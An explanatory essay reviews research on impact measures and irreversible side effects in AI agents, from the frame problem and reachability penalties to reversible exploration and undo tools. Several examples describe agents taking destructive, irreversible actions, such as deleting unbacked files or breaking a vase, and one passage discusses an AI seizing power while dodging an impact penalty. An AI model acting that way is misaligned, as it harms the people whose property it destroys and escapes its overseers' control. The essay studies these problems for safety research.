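# Can an AI do useful work without irreversibly destroying existing value?

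## What would it mean for an AI to act without destroying existing value?

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an artificial agent has changed the world. AI safety researchers proposed such measures because designers who specify a goal for an agent seldom list everything it should leave alone. The usual proposal is to subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward, in proportion to the change it has made. But useful work also consists of changing things, as when a builder clears a site or a cook uses up food. Can an impact penalty, or any other rule, let an AI do such work without irreversibly destroying existing value?

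Existing value means the value of particular things that exist now, not the total value in the world. An agent that smashes an old vase and makes two better ones has destroyed existing value, even though it may have raised the total. A change is irreversible when no available course of action can restore what was there before, which is well defined only if we state which features of the world have to be restored. For example, buying another vase reverses the breakage if the feature is "there is a vase on the table", but nothing reverses it if the feature is "this vase is intact".

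### The vase and the omelette

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, starts with two small cases. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, but a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

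Both breakages are irreversible, but the agent can reach B with the vase intact by taking a little more time, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, however long it takes. The broken vase is therefore a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not require.

The line between necessary and avoidable destruction is less firm than it looks in the examples. Read literally, "as quickly as possible" requires the agent to go through the vase, since the detour is slower. The breakage counts as avoidable only because everyone understands that the person who gave the order would accept a short delay. The amount of destruction also matters. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had already used the proverb about omelettes and eggs and added the question "How many?" If a recipe needs three eggs, breaking the other nine in the carton is still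 avoidable.

### Where the problem came from

The side-effects problem has a precedent in 1960s work on formal logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions so that a program could work out what a plan would lead to. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They could not complete the proof until they added a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book. With *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, they might need *mn* such premises. They published this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. *The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987) defines it as the problem of avoiding having to state everything that an action does not change. The side-effects problem is its counterpart for goals, since the designer wants to avoid having to list everything that ought to stay the same.

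Weld and Etzioni moved from describing actions to restraining them. They imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they gave the agent's planner two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids any step that makes a protected condition false. It takes priority over the user's order, so the agent refuses if it can free the space only by deleting protected files. A "restore" rule requires the agent to put things back by the end of its plan, but the order takes priority if the two conflict. Both rules are defined relative to the state of the world when the user gave the order, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. The scheme protects only the conditions that somebody has written down, and it assumes that the agent is the sole cause of change.

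With a general measure of impact, the designer would not have to list everything the AI should preserve. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked for help in building such a measure. The post describes an AI whose reward rises with each paperclip it makes, up to a thousand. The AI is also penalised for the difference between the world with it and a world where a chance event had erased its code before it could run. One commenter replied that an AI trying to minimise a huge penalty over the whole world would end up exerting a great deal of power, because it would try to cancel every side effect of its existence.

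*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists side effects first among five practical research problems. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path, and the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for damaging the vase, but would then need others for the electrical socket, the wall and everything else the robot might damage. An objective that covers one feature of a large environment implicitly gives all the others zero value, so the agent will disrupt any of them for even a tiny gain. The paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of it, because the present state of things already reflects human preferences to some degree, which makes a random change more likely to be bad than good. This is an empirical assumption that may not hold, and much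 of the later work depends on it.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) expressed the idea as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ scores the task, $R$ scores the impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact counts. To measure impact, they proposed taking millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and estimating how much switching on the AI changes their probabilities. No single fact needs to matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing most of them.

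### States, rewards and doing nothing

Later proposals mostly use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward on the $k$-th step by $\gamma^{k-1}$.

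The value function $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows the best policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the best policy afterwards, so $V(s)$ is the largest Q-value available in $s$. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that it has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

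An example with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose the agent starts at A, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 on reaching B. The path through the vase takes four steps and the path around it takes six. Going straight on has a Q-value of $0.9^3$, about 0.73, and stepping aside has a Q-value of $0.9^5$, about 0.59. The no-op has a Q-value of $0.9^4$, about 0.66, because the short path is still open after one idle step. None of these values depends on whether the vase breaks, so an agent that maximises reward will break it, and would do so even if the path around it were only one step longer.

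### The penalty and its baseline

An impact penalty puts the vase into the sum. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has actually brought about and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the agent's effects are compared. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ (some papers write $\beta$) sets how heavily that number counts against task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that most proposals fit this form. They explain its purpose by splitting the reward an agent ought to have into a part about the task and a part about everything else. Designers build an agent for a task, so they can usually anticipate what belongs in the first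 part. The second part is the frame problem again, and the penalty is a coarse stand-in for it.

With the same invented numbers, let $d$ be 1 for a broken object, applied once, on the second step, when the breakage happens. The short path is now worth $0.73 - 0.9\lambda$ and the detour 0.59, so the agent avoids breaking the vase once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15. Now suppose an omelette has the same reward and timing and takes one egg. The only alternative is to do nothing, which gets no reward, so the agent cooks as long as $\lambda$ stays below 0.81. Any weight between those limits produces the right behaviour in both cases. This is how Krakovna and colleagues mean the penalty to work: it should outweigh a small gain in time but not the whole point of the task. But if the recipe takes six eggs and $d$ counts each one, the upper limit drops to 0.135, which is below the lower limit, and no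 weight handles both cases. The formula compares only the sizes of the reward and the penalty, and doesn't account for whether a breakage is necessary.

A flat prohibition would not do better. If a designer forbids the agent from ever making the starting state unreachable, the agent can't make the omelette, however large the reward.

For the deviation measure, the two best-developed candidates are relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. For the baseline, three choices are standard:

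- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began to run.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action.

The inaction baseline has two versions. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on, while Krakovna and colleagues use one in which the agent is present and takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that these can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, people walk around a robot that stands idle in a corridor. The no-op is clear enough in a simulation, but Victoria Krakovna conceded in an interview on the podcast AXRP that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined".

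Most of these ideas were developed for settings with a definite end. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests for side effects on a small board where an agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. A score hidden from the agent drops by 5 if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps, after which the program resets the board, including the box. An open-ended agent has no final step and no reset, and its tasks and abilities keep changing. Weld and Etzioni's "restore" rule applies at the end of a plan, so it would never take effect for such an agent unless somebody first divided its work into separate jobs.

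### Three readings of the question

Asking whether an AI can work without irreversibly destroying existing value can mean three things, depending on how much the speaker wants to rule out.

On the *strict reading*, the AI must make no irreversible change at all. If every physical detail counts, this rules out everything, including standing still. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that, in purely physical terms, "everything done or not done has an impact", at least on the probabilities of what follows, since particles end up in different places and the differences compound. The strict reading is usable only with a list of which features count. It then allows the detour around the vase if the list includes vases but not carpet wear, and forbids the omelette if the list includes eggs.

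The *value reading* asks for no irreversible loss of anything valuable. This is closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein called "no important impact". By that standard, it matters little if a president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Someone must therefore decide what is important. On AXRP, Krakovna said it was probably impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and neutral about values. She recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, perhaps nobody cares, but if it was special, something valuable is permanently lost. The omelette is a hard case on this reading. An egg is valuable to its buyer mainly because it can be eaten, so it is not obvious that cooking it destroys that value rather than realizing it.

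The *proportionate reading* allows only as much irreversible loss as the task justifies. Making the omelette is acceptable on this reading if the agent breaks only the eggs it needs, but breaking the vase is not. Developers of deployed assistants have adopted something like this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, asks the assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action proportionate to the objective. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The approved response offers to archive them, so that the user can recover any that matter, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. If an irreversible step is unavoidable, the assistant should try to limit the damage in case the plan fails, for instance by making a backup or doing a dry run first.

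The penalty formula also fits the proportionate reading, with $\lambda$ setting how much task reward is needed to offset a given amount of damage. A large enough reward can therefore justify any damage. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein cap $u$, the score for the task, but not $R$. The cap limits the loss that a task can justify, but the designer has to set it before knowing what the agent will encounter.

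## Does every action destroy something for good?

If every physical detail counts, the strict reading, which allows no irreversible change, rules out even doing nothing. One reason is that entropy rises. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy and matter have spread out among the arrangements open to them, and by the second law of thermodynamics it does not fall in an isolated system. A robot that draws 100 watts for an hour releases 360,000 joules of heat, which adds about 1,200 joules per kelvin of entropy at room temperature (about 300 kelvin). A cooling unit could pump the heat out of the room, but it would release even more heat outside. Switching the robot off avoids this increase, but other irreversible changes continue, such as coffee cooling on the table.

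Rahaman and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could use this drift towards disorder to learn which changes are hard to reverse. Lindner and colleagues list the idea as an alternative to impact penalties. But disorder is a poor guide to value, because burning a kilogram of love letters releases about as much heat as burning a kilogram of blank paper.

### Small disturbances and different people

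Small disturbances can also grow. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states lead to very different outcomes. If a disturbance doubled in size every day, it would be about a trillion times larger after forty days. Nye's *Chaos and Constraints* (2014) starts from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's example of a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat sets off a tornado in Texas. Even a hermit who only tended a garden would make millions of small movements over a lifetime, and Nye thinks it virtually certain that some would change events dramatically.

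MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reach a similar result but consider chaos a distraction. Chaotic systems often keep to a stable overall pattern, which can make them less sensitive to a small push than some simpler systems. They base their argument on human reproduction instead. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person then comes to exist and delays other people in turn.

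MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 days of other people's lives. The figure is cautious, because at one child per 80-year lifetime, that many days would include about 24 on which someone conceived a child. They also cite American statistics showing that a driver has three or four accidents over a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are deadly. Together these imply that about one driver in a hundred will be in a deadly accident. An errand that changes who is on the road in fifty years can therefore be expected to cause some deaths and prevent others.

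All of this is irreversible, since nothing can bring back the conception that would have happened, but not all of it is a loss of existing value. A child who has not been conceived does not exist yet, so replacing one future child with another destroys nothing that exists now. But the victim of a later crash may well be alive today, and harm to that person would be a loss of existing value.

### Describing the world more coarsely

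Armstrong and Levinstein call this the "fundamental challenge" for low-impact AI. They compare the world given $X$, the event that a signal switches the AI on, with the world given $\neg X$, the event that the signal gets lost in a noisy wire. If we describe worlds down to the last particle, no world is possible in both cases, because each contains either a running AI or an idle one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is therefore infinite whatever the AI does.

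The billions of facts in their proposal, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, get round this because they are coarse. Two worlds count as the same if every chosen fact has the same value in both. If $V_w$ is the list of those values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

which is the largest change in the probability of any single list. The designer must leave out facts that depend directly on the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, but can include the electricity use of a whole region, where the AI's share disappears in the noise. An AI that already controlled the world could set every fact to whatever value it liked. The penalty therefore has to deter it earlier, while seizing power would still disturb some of the facts.

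The formula matters as much as the choice of facts. Suppose a thousand independent yes-or-no facts describe the world and, without the AI, each is as likely to be true as false. Every possible list then has a probability of $2^{-1000}$. If the AI permanently fixed 900 of the facts, the remaining possible lists would each have a probability of $2^{-100}$, so $R$ would still be practically zero. Adding up the differences over all lists would give a large total for this AI, but it could also do so for harmless ones. With a billion such facts, moving each from 50 to 50.01 per cent would bring the sum almost to its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein say "softer" versions of their formula could work, but do not settle on one.

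The facts measured must also matter. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an objection from Armstrong. Suppose designers try to avoid value judgements by measuring the AI's effect on large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. The AI calculates that its activity has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

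All living people together have a mass of about $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ kilograms, and the Earth has about 13 trillion times as much. If impact is mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth by one metre has as much impact as moving all of humanity about three times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

The AI in this example can estimate the shift in the orbits, so we can't dismiss it as an unpredictable effect of chaos. The shift just matters much less to people than their lives do. Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure needs some specification of what is relevant to humans. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's alternatives also relies on human concerns. It checks that switching on the AI makes little expected difference to any of a large set of utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. They want the set to cover roughly everything that people may care about. Such a measure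 can count extinction as a larger impact than a shifted orbit, but only because somebody has put human concerns into it.

### The paralysis argument

Moral philosophy has a version of the same problem. Many people believe that it is harder to justify harming someone than to justify failing to help. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this belief, together with the distant effects of ordinary acts, implies that we should do as little as possible. They do not recommend this. They present it as an absurd result, which puts pressure on the belief. Their argument has six main premises:

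1. Almost everything we do causes many distant harms and benefits, which together matter more than the effects we can foresee.
2. We have no more reason to expect a given distant harm or benefit if we act than if we stay still.
3. If a distant harm results from our action, we have done harm. If it comes about while we stay still, we have only allowed it.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
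5. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for giving an equal benefit.
6. Reasons for giving a benefit are not stronger than reasons for letting others receive it.

Premise 5 comes from a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is racing to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on the path. Most people think the driver must stop. The difference between doing and allowing cannot fully explain this, because the driver would also be actively saving five people, so we have to add that harms outweigh equal benefits. For premise 6, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine you have the only vial of a drug. You can save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. If saving people yourself mattered much more than letting others save them, you should use the drug yourself, which seems clearly wrong.

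They also assume that when we don't know the outcome, we should weigh each possibility by its probability. To see how the premises combine, suppose a death we cause counts as −3, a death we allow counts as −1, and a saved life counts as +1 whether we save it or allow it to be saved. Suppose also that a distant event is equally likely to kill or save one person. Its expected score is $(-3+1)/2 = -1$ if it results from our going out, and $(-1+1)/2 = 0$ if it happens while we stay at home. A thousand such events make going out worse than staying at home by 1,000, which far outweighs the benefit of a bag of groceries.

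MacAskill and Mogensen make the same point with a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone, depending on the number. They think anyone who accepts the usual constraints on harming should clearly refuse to roll. But driving to the supermarket is much like rolling the dice many times.

Nye had already argued that any way of staying alive will probably kill about as many strangers as it saves, so a strong constraint on killing would require us to waste away or kill ourselves. Nye takes this as evidence against such constraints. People who add up harms and benefits avoid the problem, because the unforeseeable ones cancel out on average. But an AI penalized for every kind of change can't avoid it this way, because an unplanned rescue adds to its penalty instead of offsetting an unplanned death.

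### Replies to the argument

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim at the distant future, for example by working to reduce the risk of human extinction. This removes the contrast in premise 1 between small foreseeable benefits and vast unforeseeable effects, because the intended benefits are now vast too. But it permits very little else, and they accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

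*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even this is not allowed. Whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes future suffering on an enormous scale more likely. If harms weigh much more than benefits, that risk should rule out the work. This is a good objection against anyone who accepts a strong version of premise 5.

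The essay mainly disputes the strength of that premise. Having a child also leads to countless unknown harms and benefits, yet most people who believe in constraints on harming do not think it wrong to have children. The essay infers that their constraint must be too weak to produce paralysis, perhaps because the benefits of most lives greatly outnumber the harms. But a better ratio of benefits to harms does not answer the argument as MacAskill and Mogensen set it out. Suppose the distant event saves a life four times out of five. With the weights above, going out now scores +0.2, but staying at home scores +0.6, because by premise 2 the same benefits are just as likely if one stays. To make going out the better choice, the essay would have to reject another premise as well.

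Several replies deny premise 3, that we do the distant harms. In one of the essay's examples, you cut off a driver in traffic without knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later and goes a little differently. In a sense you caused that particular robbery, but you did not harm its victims. This seems right, but a distant crash isn't quite the same. The bank was going to be robbed anyway, whereas the person who dies in the crash might otherwise have lived while someone else died. The reply works better if we care about how many people die than if we care about which people die.

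Others say that we do not do harm when it results from another person's free choice or from a very long chain of causes. MacAskill and Mogensen answer the first claim with the example of an arms dealer, who should refuse to supply a murderous dictator even though a competitor will make the sale. They answer the second with a sealed box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press its button, someone will die, and you will plainly have killed that person, however complicated the box is.

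Another objection to premise 3 is that you can also do harm by staying still. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you don't get up, you suffocate them. MacAskill and Mogensen think this case is unusual but admit they can't say exactly why, and they are "not totally confident" that their argument favours staying still.

Another reply is to keep premises 4 and 5 only for harms that we intend or use as a means. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a post on Richard Chappell's philosophy blog, credits this reply to David O'Brien. Someone who drives to the supermarket does not intend to cause a crash in fifty years, so the constraint would not apply. But the post points out that it would not apply to Foot's driver either. Nye adds a case in which you can save five patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by running over four people on the way to fetch medicine.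 Under the narrower constraint, you should run over the four. This reply is therefore too weak for those who want a constraint against killing bystanders.

### Counting only predictable effects

The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee should not usually concern us morally. On this view, the distant effects in premise 1 give us no reasons at all. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how likely an effect must be to count as foreseeable. If we ignore any risk below some fixed probability, we can press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below that threshold. But if we then learn that it might kill a million people, with the same probability, surely we should reconsider. The threshold therefore has to depend on what is at stake, which means we are again weighing outcomes by their probability.

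Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another way to set unpredictable effects aside: comparing probabilities instead of single histories. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. If we compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, the breakfast changed the government. But if, before breakfast, Alice had a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the voter ate, the probabilities are the same and the breakfast had no impact by this measure. Naiff and Goel take a similar view. Lifting a finger may change who is conceived, but people who speak of avoiding side effects usually mean effects that somebody could predict to some degree.

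A commenter on the forum essay applies much the same idea to causation. When we say that carbon emissions caused floods in Lisbon, we mean that they made such floods more likely, not merely that the weather would have been different without them, since that is true of almost everything. In this sense, your mother's schoolteacher did not cause your birth, and a trip to the supermarket does not cause a crash in fifty years.

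If an action counts as destructive only when it makes a loss more likely, ordinary work doesn't count merely because it has unpredictable effects. A robot that carries a box across a room may change next month's weather, but it doesn't change the chance of a storm. Losses that we can predict still count, such as the eggs used in an omelette or the petrol burned by a car.

Comparing probabilities also means taking a side in the moral dispute. Suppose the enchanted dice could kill or save anyone in the world. Rolling them would hardly change any person's chance of dying, or the likely number of deaths, so the measured change would be close to zero. A commenter on another forum page, *Mogensen and MacAskill, The Paralysis Argument*, defends a similar view, suggesting that constraints should apply to the foreseeable effects on each person.

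MacAskill and Mogensen's counterexample is a town that considers buying a computer-controlled ambulance. The ambulance will run over a pedestrian if it has to in order to save a larger number of patients on board, and nobody can stop it. Everyone in the town may have a better chance of survival with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. This is less obvious than they suggest. Towns already accept that speeding ambulances will occasionally kill someone, because they save many more.

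Whether an effect is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limited foresight makes their approach easier, because the two probabilities are closer together when the AI can't work out the details. An AI that could foresee the effect of the apricots would have to count the election as its own impact. Lindner and colleagues add that using coarse facts doesn't remove the problem, because small disturbances can change some of them, such as the weather on a particular day.

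Finally, an effect can be hard to detect because the loss is complete. Armstrong and Levinstein consider measuring an AI's impact by how much evidence of it remains at a later date, perhaps after fifty years. The more data an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run, the lower its impact. They compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no surviving record. But if an AI burned the only copies of some letters that nobody else had read, that might also be undetectable after fifty years. To protect the letters, a measure would have to compare the worlds with and without the AI soon after the fire, and include the letters among the facts it compares.

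## Can an agent keep to reversible steps?

An agent that took only steps it could undo would not burn the only copy of a letter, and nobody would have to estimate its effects on distant things such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Robotics researchers developed rules of this kind because a robot that learns by trial and error may break or get stuck before it has learned anything.

### Being able to return

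Many learning algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so an agent can eventually recover from every mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up.

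They asked instead that the robot keep a way home. Suppose it leaves its home state $s_0$, and somebody recalls it at a random time, when it is in state $S_T$. Its policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\right] \geq \delta$$

where the average covers both chance and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. A single return policy has to serve for all the maps that the robot considers possible. In one of their examples, the robot knows for certain that a way back exists but not which of two routes it is, so setting out is unsafe.

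The condition applies to whole plans, not to single steps. If each crossing of a ridge carries a 1 per cent risk of getting stuck, a robot with $\delta = 0.98$ may cross at most twice. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their program checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rules out some safe plans.

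The test used a simulated rover in a real Martian landscape, two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5. With no safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater. With $\delta = 0.98$ it learned more than twice as much about the terrain in 15,000 steps, and with $\delta = 0.7$ about eleven times as much. With $\delta = 1$, safe exploration was impossible. The safety condition therefore made the rover more useful, as long as it allowed some risk.

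This rule protects only the robot's ability to get home. A rover can crush a fossil and still drive back to where it started. The rule does not fully protect the rover either, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) found in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. In their simulation, the rover had to check both that it could return and that each step was safe. When it checked only whether it could return, it treated every place as reachable, including dangerous ones. When it checked only the danger of each step, it soon reached a spot with no safe way onward.

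### Learning what can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's robot had to reason about possible maps, whereas *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to undo its work. The agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for returning to the start. Before each action, the program checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{min}$, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this Q-value is roughly the probability of getting back to the start.

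In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to reset the environment by 78 per cent, without slowing learning. In another gridworld, two goals gave the same reward, but the agent could never leave one of them once it arrived. It learned to go to the other goal, which is the same kind of choice as taking the detour around the vase. But the reset policy starts untrained, so it can miss dangerous states early on.

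In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events. Ferret (2021) explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass on the table always comes before the same glass in pieces on the floor. A dropped ball bounces back up, so either position may come first. The researchers showed a neural network two observations in random order and trained it to predict which came earlier. If its prediction was confident, they treated the change as irreversible.

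Let $\bar\phi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that, of the original state $s$ and the state that follows action $a$, the original comes later. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the true probability that the agent returns to $s$ under its current policy. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that

$$\bar\phi(s,a) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(s,a)$$

so an estimate close to zero means that the agent will hardly ever get back. The reverse does not follow, since an action can have a high estimate and still be hard to undo.

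One version of the method uses the estimate to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for irreversible steps, and the other uses it to block those steps. In a test with a stone path across a lawn, an agent with the block learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly. However, the network was first trained on the walks of an agent that moved at random, so collecting the training data had already caused the damage. That damage is harmless in a simulation, but an agent moving at random in a real room full of vases could break them.

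The penalty version played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a target is next to a wall. The penalty version solved virtually all of 1,000 levels, so it must have made irreversible pushes where they were needed. A ban on irreversible pushes would have made about half the levels impossible.

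### What happened to these methods

Later researchers still estimated reversibility but changed how the agent uses the estimate. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses a classifier to judge whether it is already in an irreversible state, so that it can ask a person for help.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) objected in *Learning to Undo* that a network trained on an agent's own behaviour can judge a step irreversible just because the agent never reverses it. If the agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the training data contain no evidence that it can walk back. They also objected that the method never undoes anything, whereas their program returns the agent to its previous state after a bad step. This reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent in a simple cliff-walking game. But such a game can restore an earlier state with one line of code, and a robot that has driven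 off a real cliff can't be restored that way.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) found another gap in the order-based method. Once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, every later observation of it is the same. The order of those observations then carries no information, so the network cannot tell a permanent loss from a harmless pause.

Their benchmark has a setting that makes traps larger or harder to escape without making the task itself harder. They compared agents that have to recover on their own with agents that get a fresh start after each attempt. As the traps got larger or harder to escape, more of the agents that had to recover on their own got stuck permanently, including agents trained with *Leave no Trace*. When the traps had the same shape but were escapable, no agents got stuck under any of the methods they compared.

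Small risks also add up. If every step carries at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding it for $t$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, that limit is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and one in 22,000 after 10,000 steps. An agent that runs indefinitely has a chance of never failing permanently only if its risk per step keeps falling fast enough.

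Predicting a loss is also easier than preventing it. Shaik and Venkataraman built a monitor that takes over when the agent is about to do something irreversible. In one test, a robot arm faced a cube already sliding towards the edge of a table. With the dial at a middle setting, the monitor predicted falls almost perfectly, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cube still fell about 71 per cent of the time, with or without the monitor, because the arm could not get in front of it.

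### Reachability as a penalty

To turn reversibility into a penalty, we need a number for how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for slow routes. The unreachability penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95, so the penalty is 0.05. If there is no way back, the penalty is 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the length of the route does not matter, and only changes that the agent may be unable to undo cost anything.

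Krakovna and colleagues tested the unreachability penalty on the box-pushing board from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could push it back later. The agent with this penalty pushed the box into the corner under the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, even at the best of the eight penalty weights tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 300.

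Both pushes earn the maximum penalty because neither lets the agent return to the exact earlier state. The agent can push the box back after pushing it to the right, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the longer route.

A coarser description of the state would solve this case. If the state recorded only the box's position, the penalty with $\gamma_r = 1$ would be 0 for the push to the right and 1 for the push into the corner. But the penalty would still not reflect the amount of damage. Because it is measured against the starting state, it reaches its maximum when the agent breaks one vase, and the agent can then break ninety-nine more without increasing it. Krakovna and colleagues address this with relative reachability, which also considers all the other states that have become harder to reach.

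### Restoring the state without restoring the value

An agent can return the state exactly to the baseline and still have caused a serious loss that the state doesn't include. Suppose a care robot locks a resident in a bedroom for an afternoon and then opens the door. If the state includes only the positions of people and doors, the robot could have restored the baseline state at any moment, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is zero throughout. Adding the resident's memories to the state would make the afternoon irreversible, but it would also make every conversation irreversible.

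Copies cause a different problem, as with the replacement vase. If an agent burns a letter and prints a perfect replica, the penalty counts the letter as restored unless the state description distinguishes the original from the copy.

### Undo for language-model agents

Software seems better suited to reversible work, since a program can copy the existing state before changing it. By 2026, many researchers were building tools to do this for language-model agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore.

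*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's context and working folder at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier snapshot. The program then restores the files and adds a short note on what went wrong, so that the agent does not repeat the attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks, two models finished more work this way than when they carried on without going back or started again from the beginning. They also did better than when a second model rejected any action it considered unsafe. Letting an agent undo mistakes can therefore help it get more done than trying to prevent every mistake in advance.

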